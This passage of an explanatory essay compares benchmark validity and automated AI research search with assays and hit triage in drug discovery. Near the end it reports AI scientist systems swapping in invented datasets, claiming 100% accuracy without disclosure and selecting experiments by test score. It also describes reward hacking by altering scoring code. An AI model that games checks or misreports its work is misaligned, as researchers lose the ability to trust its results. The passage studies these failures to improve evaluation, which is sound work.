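If benchmarks followed the same pattern, valid ones would fall out of use as models mastered the underlying skill, while poor ones would stay in use. The prediction about valid benchmarks has some support. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task.

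The second half fits benchmarks badly, since developers abandon poor ones too. OpenAI dropped both versions of SWE-bench because they were flawed. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks and found more saturation among the 40 with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked test questions, than among the other 20. The faulty benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9, so age may explain the difference. Either way, there is no evidence in these data that poor benchmarks last longer.

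The difference probably arises because researchers stop using the two kinds of test for different reasons. They stop using a disease model when patients have good drugs, and a bad disease model can't lead to those. They stop using a benchmark when scores reach its ceiling, which can happen because AI models have learned the skill, but also because they have seen the answers or because developers have trained them for that kind of question. The fact that researchers have stopped using a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that it was valid.

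How many benchmarks are saturated depends on the definition. Akhtar's team compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the measurement error, SE:

saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

A value near 1 means that the top five models are practically indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the team calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n. For a benchmark with 500 questions and scores of 81% and 77%, this gives a saturation of 0.90, but counting all 500 questions gives 0.09. The ranking hardly changed between the two methods, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The figure of 29 is therefore much less certain than comparisons of saturation between benchmarks.

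A version of the hypothesis may still hold for kinds of skill. Skills that are easy to score, such as answering exam questions, get valid benchmarks that models soon master, while skills that are hard to score, such as choosing a worthwhile research problem, may have only poor benchmarks for years. The average validity of the benchmarks in use could then fall, as the average validity of proxy assays may have done in drug discovery. To test this, researchers would need estimates of ρ for old and new benchmarks.

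### How long a validity estimate lasts

In drug discovery, it takes years, sometimes decades, to find out whether a laboratory model predicted the right thing, according to Scannell and colleagues. Engineers can check a set of coding tasks in weeks, and a machine learning laboratory could compare benchmark scores with experts' judgments of finished work within months. Machine learning researchers could therefore find and replace a bad proxy long before drug researchers would know they had one.

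Despite this advantage, benchmarks lose validity faster than assays do. Human biology barely changes, so a good estimate of an assay's validity should hold for decades as long as chemists keep testing similar compounds. Benchmarks, however, measure models that keep improving. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the easy questions stop separating models first, so a shrinking share of the test is informative. A ρ measured on last year's models may therefore be too high for this year's, even if nobody has cheated or overused the test.

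*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) asserts that the useful life of a benchmark has shrunk from years to months. It advises designers to make new benchmarks so hard that the best models initially score 0.1–10%. SWE-bench Pro, where scores started at 23.3%, fits the claim that useful lives have shrunk, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the question as open. To settle it, researchers would need an agreed definition of a useful benchmark and dated scores with their uncertainties.

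Fast checking helps only if someone does it early. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, when the benchmark was already a standard measure of progress. If a validity study takes six months and a benchmark is useful for a year, researchers get six months of informed use before they have to start again with a replacement whose ρ is unknown.

A less precise check before researchers adopt a benchmark could save some of that time. Scannell and colleagues recommend judging disease models on four things: how closely the biology matches the human disease, whether the test resembles the eventual treatment and measures the same result, how carefully researchers run it, and what range of cases it applies to. They estimate that an expert on Alzheimer's disease would need several weeks to adapt such a framework and a week or two to assess each rodent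 model.

The second item might have exposed a problem with tirilazad, a failed stroke drug. In 19 animal studies, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the trials typically received it after five hours. The same item would have caught the SWE-bench tests that required function names the tasks didn't mention. The third covers leaked answers. The fourth covers the benchmark's scope: SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to 12 Python projects and may be a poor measure of the ability to design new software.

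Quick checks work best for outcomes that appear quickly. Engineers can tell within a day whether a fix is correct, but it may take years to learn whether the software is easy to maintain or whether a research result proves useful. For those slower outcomes, an expert's approval is itself a proxy, and machine learning researchers have to wait for the actual result, much as drug researchers do.

AI can also reduce the work of checking benchmarks. OpenAI reports that models can now inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts more deeply than was once practical. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, however, the agents found fewer faults than the engineers. The largest gap was in tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A laboratory that left the checking to agents would therefore be most likely to miss faults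 that inflate its models' scores.

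## Search strategies that cheap automatic evaluation allows

A chemist who waits two weeks for a result has to choose each experiment carefully. Software that can score a candidate in minutes, for a few cents, can try thousands of them, basing each on the results of the last. This works only if the score is reliable, because errors in it have more chances to send a long search in the wrong direction.

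### How an evolutionary program search works

Google DeepMind built an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023 to work on open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues wrote a short program that adds points to a set in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. They left open only the function that assigns the priorities, and their starting version gave every point the same priority. Separate code checks the finished set and returns its size as the score.

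The search then runs in a loop. The system draws two earlier versions of the function from a store, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, and a language model writes the next version in the series. Another machine runs the new version and scores the result. The system discards versions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set, and adds the rest to the store for use in later prompts.

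If every prompt used the best program so far, the search could get stuck refining one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore divides its stored programs into "islands" that develop separately. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

After about a million programs, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. But only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The researchers estimate that repeating a run on a related problem, which took about two million programs, would take two days and cost $800–1,400.

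The supplement also shows that the language model contributed a lot. When the researchers replaced it with hand-designed random edits, the search stalled well short of the goal, even after more than 50 million programs. Feedback mattered too, since the same model did much worse when it was given only the original prompt, without its earlier successes.

### From millions of programs to hundreds

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later coding agent, follows the same cycle with stronger language models. It edits whole files of code, and its prompts include more information about earlier attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it needs thousands of samples from the language model where FunSearch needed millions. It can therefore use far more computing to test each candidate, up to about 100 hours. Users can save computing by arranging the tests in order of difficulty, so that only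 programs that do well on the quick tests go on to the long ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

For most of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for answers instead of writing the answers directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

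Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On an easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate answers.

More recent papers focus on cost. *FrugalEvo* (2026) measures gain per unit of cost instead of gain after a fixed number of rounds. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) finds that most progress comes early in a search and that cheap models capture much of it, which suggests saving the expensive model for later. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that the ShinkaEvolve system reached leading results on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten circle-packing records for a total of $28, using a single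 script that keeps only the current best program.

These systems worked on different problems, so the fall from a million samples to 150 overstates how much more efficient the method has become. A low price for a successful run can also leave out the cost of failed runs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that results vary so much between runs that it is expensive to tell whether a new search method is better.

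### Agents that edit training code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a simpler version of the idea to machine learning in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, gives a coding agent a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on one chip. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the loss, which here is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the old script.

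One overnight run completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy then left the agent running for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied all 20 to a larger model, which was still fairly small (Fortune, 2026). The time that model needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had not been optimising for the larger model, so this speedup is better evidence than the fall in loss.

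A second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy said he had told the agent to take ideas from the public speed contest that produced the Muon optimiser. Some of the changes that helped added new parts to the model's design, which an ordinary tuning program can't do because it only adjusts settings. But the agent was drawing on other people's ideas, much as the models in TasteVal mostly combined published methods.

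Other developers have used such loops on different problems. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that improved all three of the training recipes they started from, with no human help during the search. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent wrote software that identifies which Quran verses a person has recited. On data kept out of the search, the software did about ten times better than a version that engineers had refined over months, and it has replaced that version in the final product.

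The largest claim is for ASI-ARCH, a system that designs neural networks. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by the system's developers, reports 106 new leading architectures from nearly 2,000 experiments. The importance of this result depends on how many of the designs would keep their lead if another team retrained them.

### The price of one evaluation

The table compares these evaluations with the main tests in drug discovery. The laboratory costs are rough order-of-magnitude estimates because prices vary widely. The chip costs assume $2 per hour, the rate the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.

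| Evaluation | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One FunSearch program, including writing it | $0.0004–0.0007 | Seconds to minutes |
| One five-minute training run | About $0.17 | 5 minutes |
| One of AlphaEvolve's largest evaluations | Up to about $200 | Hours, if run in parallel |
| One well in a robotic screen | Cents to a few dollars | Days for the whole screen |
| One new compound, made and tested | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | 13 days or more |
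| One animal study | Thousands of dollars or more | Two to four weeks |

Machine learning research and drug discovery can both test candidates cheaply, since a screening well costs about as much as a short training run, but they differ in how quickly they can turn results into a new candidate. An agent can write the next version of a program in minutes. A drug screen tests compounds that already exist, and if the results suggest a better one, somebody usually has to synthesize it. A company can test a million compounds in one screen, but it can't run a thousand screens in a row with each library designed from the results of the last.

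### Long chains, restarts and poor candidates

When results come back quickly, a search can proceed through a long series of small steps. AlphaEvolve's path to its matrix multiplication methods included 15 successive edits to one program. At 13 days per round, 15 successive rounds of chemistry would take at least 195 days, and a project manager would probably demand a clear improvement well before then.

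Low cost also makes it reasonable to start again from nothing. If each run has a 4 in 140 chance of success, as FunSearch's did on the cap set problem, then

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 − (1 − 4/140)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 24 runs and 90% at 80. If a run cost $1,000, a 90% chance would cost about $80,000, which is a lot for a mathematical curiosity but little compared with the cost of a drug project. A drug company could not afford to repeat a whole project 80 times.

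When evaluating a candidate takes few resources, a search can also keep weak candidates in case they lead to better ones. FunSearch uses islands for this purpose. On one problem, it found a complete solution in two of five runs with islands and in none of five runs without them, though this is too few runs to rule out luck. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker language model sometimes improved on using the strong one alone, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches. Chemists also explore this way, but each odd molecule uses some of the project's synthesis capacity.

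Finally, a programmer can repeat a test exactly. Code that counts the points in a cap set returns the same number every time. Training runs are less predictable, but a researcher can change only the random starting values and measure how much the score changes. In a laboratory, every batch of cells and every animal is a little different. However, the language model's suggestions in an evolutionary search are random, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that this can make the results of the search as a whole harder to reproduce.

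Evolutionary searches can test many candidates at once, while an agent that reasons from each result to choose the next test must wait for that result. *The Little Scientist* suggests that testing in parallel may be better when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. That seems right if the resource is time, but if it is money, the agent should be the better choice because it needs fewer tests.

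### Docking, active learning and robot laboratories

Drug researchers come closest to this kind of search with docking, in which software models how a molecule might fit into a protein's binding pocket and estimates how tightly it would bind. Nobody has to make the molecule first, and some virtual libraries now describe billions of molecules that have never been made.

Researchers often combine docking with active learning, in which a model trained on the results so far chooses what to test next. Williams and colleagues simulated searches of this kind, each of which docked only 1,500 of about three million possible molecules, or 0.05%. A round of ten molecules took about 37.5 minutes, including retraining the model, so a full search of 150 rounds would take less than four days. The same number of laboratory rounds would take at least 1,950 days, or more than five years.

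Docking scores predict binding only roughly, and they don't predict whether a molecule will reach the right tissue or be safe. Researchers still have to buy or make the most promising molecules and test them, and faster docking doesn't speed up those steps.

Self-driving laboratories are meant to shorten the wait for results by using robots to make and test compounds and software to choose the next ones. The startup Capable claims 24 hours per experiment. Even at that rate, 700 experiments in sequence would take almost two years, compared with two days for Karpathy's agent. The laboratory could test many compounds in each round, but that helps a broad search much more than one where each experiment builds on the last. Robots also can't make cells grow or diseases progress faster.

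Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, draw a similar conclusion about science in general. They expect the bottleneck to move to physical testing as the cost of a new hypothesis approaches zero, so fields where a computer can check the answer should advance faster. They recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run, because simulations are too crude to replace experiments.

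### Why the best score is usually too high

Testing too many candidates can also mislead machine learning researchers. Suppose N candidates all have the same true value, μ, and the test adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each score. The scores will average about μ, but the best score will be higher because the search picks the candidate with the most favorable error.

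A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is never more than their sum, and each term exp(t·error) has an average of exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

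E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, so

expected best score ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The exact values are somewhat lower, at about 2.5σ above μ for 100 candidates and 3.2σ for 1,000. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the error, so the size of the test matters a lot. Suppose 100 versions of a model would each solve half of all possible coding tasks. On 500 randomly chosen tasks, σ is about 2.2 percentage points and the best version should score about 56%. On 25 tasks, σ is 10 points and the best should score about 75%.

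This assumes that each version gets its own random tasks. If all versions get the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't change which version wins. When errors have correlation r, the winner's advantage from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r).

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality and errors both follow bell curves and the test has a predictive validity of ρ, the expected share of the lead that remains in a fresh test is ρ². That share is about 80% at ρ = 0.89 and about 20% at ρ = 0.45, the figure in the earlier example of similar versions of one model.

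The same thing happens in a loop that keeps whatever improves the score. Suppose an agent makes 700 changes that have no effect and compares each run with the best so far. By symmetry, the chance that the kth run is the best yet is 1/k. Adding these chances from the second run to the 701st gives about 6, so the agent would keep about six useless changes. By then the record would be about 3.1σ above the true value. A real improvement of 1σ would have only about a 2% chance of beating that record in a single run, so the agent would probably reject it. Periodically retraining the current best version would correct the record, but it would take some extra runs.

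*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of autoresearch to an unambiguous score, since the loss either fell or didn't. The measured loss is unambiguous in this sense, but it also depends partly on chance. Karpathy's agent avoided the worst of this problem, because 700 useless changes would not have made a larger model train 11% faster.

The evidence is weaker for the loop in *TDAD* (2026), where an agent made 15 changes to a coding tool and kept four. The share of problems the tool solved rose from 12% to 60%, but each round used only 5–25 tasks from SWE-bench. If 15 versions all had a true solve rate of 12%, the best score among them on 25 tasks would average about 23%, so luck would explain only part of the gain. On five tasks, a score of 60% means three solved problems, and a version with the same 12% rate would do at least that well about once in 70 attempts.

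Docking searches have a similar weakness. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the molecules with the best predicted scores also had the most uncertain predictions. Choosing the best predictions each time increased that uncertainty, and the model tended to overestimate unfamiliar molecules.

### How much reused tests mislead in practice

Image recognition offered an early chance to measure the harm from reusing a test set, because researchers had compared models on the same test photographs from the ImageNet collection for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tested scored lower on the new photographs, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

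If the older scores had mostly reflected luck, the ranking should have changed much more. But all the models had faced the same photographs, so their errors were correlated, which limits how far luck can change a ranking. The new photographs were probably just harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the new photographs.

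This is reassuring about years of research by people, but less so about automated search. An agent can make hundreds of comparisons in a weekend, choosing each change based on the last score. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that earlier programs for designing neural networks overfitted the benchmark they were optimising.

In an analysis of MLE-bench, which scores agents on past data science competitions, the agents chose their final answer by its score on data they could see. If they had instead submitted whichever attempt did best on the hidden test, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. The visible score was therefore an imperfect guide, but the gap overstates what a better guide could achieve, because an attempt can score best on the hidden test partly by luck.

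The same question applies to ASI-ARCH's count of 106. Among 2,000 equally good designs with independent errors, about 100 would score at least 1.64σ above their true value by chance. The 106 designs may still be better than the ones they beat, and the developers may have used a much stricter threshold, but we can't tell from the count alone. An independent team would have to retrain the designs from several random starting points and tune the older designs just as carefully.

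A search can also exploit flaws in the test. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way the task did not intend, for example by changing the scoring program. A larger test set would not help, because the false score would be just as high. Developers therefore try to keep the scoring out of the agent's reach. *TDAD* made its scoring script read-only and checked it for changes. *ATTUNE* (2026), which describes an agent that speeds up model training, uses separate code to reject any setting that would change what the model is learning.

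### Automated research as fuzz testing

He and colleagues argue that automated research should work more like fuzz testing, a method for finding software bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Because crashes are rare, it also measures progress by coverage, which is the parts of the program each input reaches, and makes more changes to the inputs that reach new parts.

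Most systems for automated research use one score both to guide the search and to decide whether it has succeeded. A fuzzer separates these roles by using coverage to choose where to look next and counting only a crash or a failed safety check as a bug. He et al. want research agents to be guided in a similar way, by a measure of how much each experiment reduces uncertainty. Discoveries would be judged by a separate test that the search never optimises against. They think poor feedback limits automated research more than a shortage of ideas does.

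A measure used to guide the search must be quick enough to compute for every experiment and must correlate with real discoveries. It must also keep that correlation when an agent tries to maximise it, which is hard to achieve. For instance, an agent that seeks surprising results can get stuck on random noise, because noise never stops being surprising. Even in fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs, the fuzzer that covers the most code doesn't always find the most bugs.

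Most of the evidence cited for using feedback to guide a search comes from software. Angora, a fuzzer (a tool that tests programs on generated inputs), identifies which parts of an input affect a decision in the program and adjusts those parts in the direction that would change the decision. On one program, Angora's method satisfied 97.0% of the conditions it was trying to meet, compared with 77.4% for random changes.

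He and colleagues also tried the idea on an AI agent that had to discover the laws of simulated physical worlds. After every experiment, the agent saw how badly its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had already explored, and had to respond in one sentence before continuing. In a world with three hidden types of particle, the agent without this information submitted a law that predicted motion well enough to pass but described the forces wrongly. Its explanation scored 0.4, below the required 0.75. With the information, the agent hypothesised that the particle types might respond differently. It identified all three, and its explanation scored 1.0.

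This comparison uses only two runs, and He and colleagues present it only as proof that the idea can work. The improvement might also have come from making the agent stop and think. When they placed the same information at the top of the prompt, the agent ignored it for an entire run, so the information alone wasn't enough. A better test would use many runs and include a control in which the agent pauses for just as long but receives irrelevant information.

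He et al. argue that simply generating more candidates has diminishing returns, because the share of problems solved tends to rise only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. They accept that repeated sampling can still work well, and they propose comparing it with their method with the same budget for each. They also limit their argument to problems that someone has already defined. Their method can't be used to determine when a research agent should change the question, just as a fuzzer can't be used to determine whether it is testing the wrong program.

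### Which machine learning problems qualify

A fuzzer's final test is unusually good because a crash is easy to detect and clearly a fault. The closest match in machine learning is work to make programs faster. An agent can time the new version on the real chip and check that its output is still correct, so the score is almost the same as the goal. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way of scheduling jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it made one of the programs used to train Gemini models 23% faster. Although the test was accurate, this speedup cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the program had taken up about 5% of it.

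When an agent searches for better training recipes for small models, the loss takes little compute to measure and is hard to fake if the agent can't touch the test data. But the loss is a faithful measure of progress only if the improvement carries over to larger models. Karpathy's changes carried over to a somewhat larger model, but five-minute runs can miss faults such as the weight growth seen with Muon.

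Automated search is a much worse fit when researchers want a model that gives good advice or writes maintainable software. Another model can grade the results within seconds, but the agent running the search may learn to raise the grade without improving the results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that automation is most credible where results are structured, executable and quick to verify. By that standard, some machine learning problems suit automation better than others. A laboratory could safely let an agent run thousands of experiments on the speed of a chip program, but it might learn more about the quality of a model's advice from 20 careful comparisons judged by people.

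## Checking automated results, compared with hit triage

A large screen or an automated search produces a list of candidates that scored well, some only because of luck or a fault in the test. Chemists run a series of further tests on a hit before they work on it for months. Machine learning researchers have comparable checks, but AI systems working unsupervised don't always apply them or respond well to the results.

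### How chemists sort real hits from false ones

Hit triage depends on the quality of the original assay, so chemists measure that before they screen anything. Every plate of samples includes some wells with a compound known to work (positive controls) and some with no active compound (negative controls). Their readings give the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the controls average 100 and 20 units, Z′ is 0.63 when both standard deviations are 5 and 0.25 when both are 10. Chemists usually want at least 0.5 for a large screen. A high value means only that the assay separates its own controls. GSK's assays on isolated bacterial enzymes could have had excellent Z′-factors and still predicted little about live bacteria.

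A large screen usually tests each compound once, so the next step is to test the hits again. Suppose a hit is any reading more than three standard deviations above the average of the negative controls. Noise that follows a bell curve will then produce about 135 false hits among 100,000 inactive compounds. On average, fewer than one of the 135 would pass a second test by chance.

Chemists then test the remaining hits at a series of concentrations. When a molecule binds to a single site on a protein, its effect at concentration c, as a share of the maximum, usually follows

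effect = 1 / (1 + (IC₅₀/c)^h)

where IC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect and h, the steepness, is close to 1. The effect then rises from 9% to 91% as the concentration goes from a tenth of the IC₅₀ to ten times it. If the effect doesn't depend on the dose, the hit is probably false. A much steeper curve is also suspicious, because something other than simple binding may be responsible.

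A counter-screen tests for a specific kind of interference. In the hepatitis C replicons that use light to indicate viral copying, a compound could dim the light without affecting the virus, either by blocking the light-producing enzyme or by poisoning the cell. Chemists can detect both effects by testing the compound on the enzyme alone and on healthy cells.

Counter-screens test only for the kinds of interference that someone anticipated, so chemists also use a second assay that works on a different physical principle, such as one that measures the amount of viral genetic material directly. A compound is much less likely to distort both measurements than just one.

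Finally, chemists check what is in the vial, because some compounds break down after years in solution and a trace of metal left over from synthesis can block an enzyme. They measure the sample's purity and confirm its identity, then make or buy a fresh batch and test it. If the fresh batch has no effect, something else in the old sample probably caused the activity.

### Compounds that fool many assays

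Some false hits survive several of these steps. Aggregators, for example, are molecules that clump into tiny particles in water above a certain concentration. Proteins stick to the particles and stop working, so the compound appears to block almost any enzyme. The effect is repeatable and depends on the dose, and two assays with different detection methods may both show it. Adding a little detergent usually breaks up the particles and removes the effect, whereas a real inhibitor should still work.

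Other compounds react with many proteins, or absorb or emit light at the wavelength the assay measures. Chemists use the term pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS, for compounds that cause false readings in many kinds of test. Software can flag suspects immediately using lists of structural features common in PAINS, and some laboratories discard every compound it flags.

This practice can discard good compounds because a structural filter doesn't test them. The best-known list of suspect features, from 2010, came from six screens that all used the same light-based detection method, so a feature on it may cause no trouble in a different assay. Some approved drugs also contain flagged features. Suppose a screen gives 90 real hits and 999 false ones, and a filter removes 10% of the real hits and 30% of the false ones. The share of real hits rises only from 8% to 10%, and the project loses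 nine real hits that no later test can recover. Using the list to decide which hits need extra counter-screens takes more work but avoids that loss.

### How the odds change with each test

Scannell and Bosley give a formula for any such cascade of tests. A test's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass it, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that pass it. If A good and U bad candidates enter the cascade, the ratio of good to bad among those that leave it is

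Q = (A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × …

The table shows a hypothetical screen of 100,000 compounds, of which 100 are really active. Both tests pass 90% of active compounds. The first also passes 1% of inactive ones, and the second passes 5%.

| Stage | Real hits left | False hits left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the first test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
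| After the second test, if errors are independent | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| After the second test, if half the false hits fool both | 81 | 524 | 13% |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test multiplies the ratio of true to false hits by 18 (0.90/0.05). If half the false hits from the first test always pass the second too, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.7 (0.90/0.525). The formula needs the false positive rate among candidates that reach the second test, which is now 52.5%, even though that test would pass only 5% of inactive compounds chosen at random.

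Adding a third test with the same rates would not help if the same compounds gave false positives in it too. The share of real hits would fall slightly, from 13.4% to 12.7%, because the test would reject a tenth of the real hits and few of the false ones. A third test with independent errors would raise the share to 74%. Scannell and Bosley explain the value of counter-screens in this way. But tests that are weakly correlated with each other must still predict the outcome. In one of their simulations, the correlations between four tests, and between each test and the outcome, were all only 0.3. The simulated company had to screen about 739 candidates for each success, and 52% of the candidates that passed all four tests were still bad.

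A shared fault can also make a cascade look better than it is. Teams often judge a test by how many of its hits pass the next one. In the example, 12% of the first test's hits pass the second when errors are independent, and 56% pass when a shared fault lets half the false hits through both tests. A manager who saw only those percentages would prefer the second cascade, even though most of the hits it yields are false.

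### The same sequence for machine learning results

The table compares six checks on a machine learning result with the most similar steps in hit triage. The comparison is an analogy, since the two fields developed their checks separately.

| Check | Fault it can expose | Nearest step in hit triage |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data | A lucky run | Repeat test |
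| Test data that nobody used during the search | A score that rose because the search selected for luck | Repeat test of selected hits |
| Leakage check | Test answers that reached the model during training | Counter-screen |
| Equally tuned baseline | A gain that came from extra tuning | Comparison with a known drug in the same assay |
| Ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time | Credit given to the wrong part | Dose-response curve |
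| Independent reimplementation | An error in the original code | Fresh synthesis |

Unequal tuning can create a large false gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores across settings follow the same bell curve. If a researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method's best score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations higher. Rerunning with new seeds would not remove this gain, because the setting chosen for the new method does work better than the one tried for the old.

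An ablation varies the supposed cause to see whether the effect follows, much as a dose-response curve does. *AutoResearch* reports that EvoMap's system did this by adding components rather than removing them. It added three, one at a time, to its method for matching aerial images to captions, which raised the score by 1.05, 0.15 and 0.65 points. The 0.15-point gain could easily be chance unless repeated runs show otherwise. This order of tests also can't show whether the third component needs the second.

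Independent reimplementation is the most demanding check, because another team has to rebuild the method from its description. It would probably catch an error like weight decay added at the wrong point in the Muon optimiser. Drug companies similarly repeat published biology before they start a project. Kannt and Wieland (2016), in *Managing risks in drug discovery*, describe one analysis in which researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies, and another in which more than two-thirds of 57 drug projects ran into major discrepancies with the published data. They warn that "reproducibility" has no settled definition, so the exact rates are uncertain. They still recommend repeating the key studies before any long and costly project.

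### Why reruns cannot remove a shared fault

If a researcher compares two methods in n pairs of runs, the average measured gain is approximately

measured gain = true gain + b + noise/√n

where b is an error that affects every comparison equally. More runs shrink the noise but leave b unchanged.

Suppose a change to a model is worthless, but leaked test answers add 0.8 points to its score, and the noise in one comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. A single comparison would be weak evidence of an improvement. After 25 comparisons, the average gain would still be about 0.8 points, but its standard error would be only 0.2. Chance alone would produce an average that large about once in 30,000 attempts, so the reruns would make a worthless change look almost certainly useful.

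Biologists have made this mistake for years at a time. Kannt and Wieland describe a cell line that researchers used as drug-resistant breast cancer for two decades, in more than 300 studies, before others showed that it was ovarian cancer. Careful repeats with the same cells would have given consistent results. A study of 122 cancer cell lines found that 30% were misidentified.

A machine learning researcher can inspect every line of code and every training example, which a biologist can't do with the parts of a cell. But code is so easy to copy that one error can spread to every run and to every project that reuses the code. A second check also often uses the same data, the same software libraries and sometimes the same language model, whereas chemists can check a hit with a second assay that relies on a different physical principle.

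EvoMap tries to make its checks more independent by assigning them to a fresh agent that sees the hypothesis, plan and experimental records but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. This should make the reviewer less likely to accept mistaken reasoning, though it is less likely to help if both agents run on the same model and misunderstand the method in the same way. In the developers' own audit of the image-matching project, their system had 5 confirmed faults, while rival systems had 11–27.

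### Four failure modes in AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a research project from idea to paper. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting experiments by their test scores. A language model may already have seen any public dataset, so Luo and colleagues invented the task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

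To detect training on test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had not trained on the test data should then score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset. The AI Scientist did this in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in 3 of those. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the substitution.

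Luo and colleagues also found that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily, and saw no sign that they deliberately favored flattering ones. When the instructions listed one of two equally valid metrics first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. With the order reversed, it usually reported both.

The choice of benchmarks was partly arbitrary too. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, and in 82% of its selections Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets only when it was shown the best previous score on each. Datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when those scores were shown and 18% when they were hidden.

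The clearest fault was selection by test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked by their training and validation scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A sound selection step would ignore test scores, so the reversal wouldn't change its choices. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist chose the top-ranked experiment in 82% of trials and never chose the bottom-ranked one. Afterwards, it chose the top-ranked experiment in 31.5% of trials and the bottom-ranked in 49%. Agent Laboratory's preference for the top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

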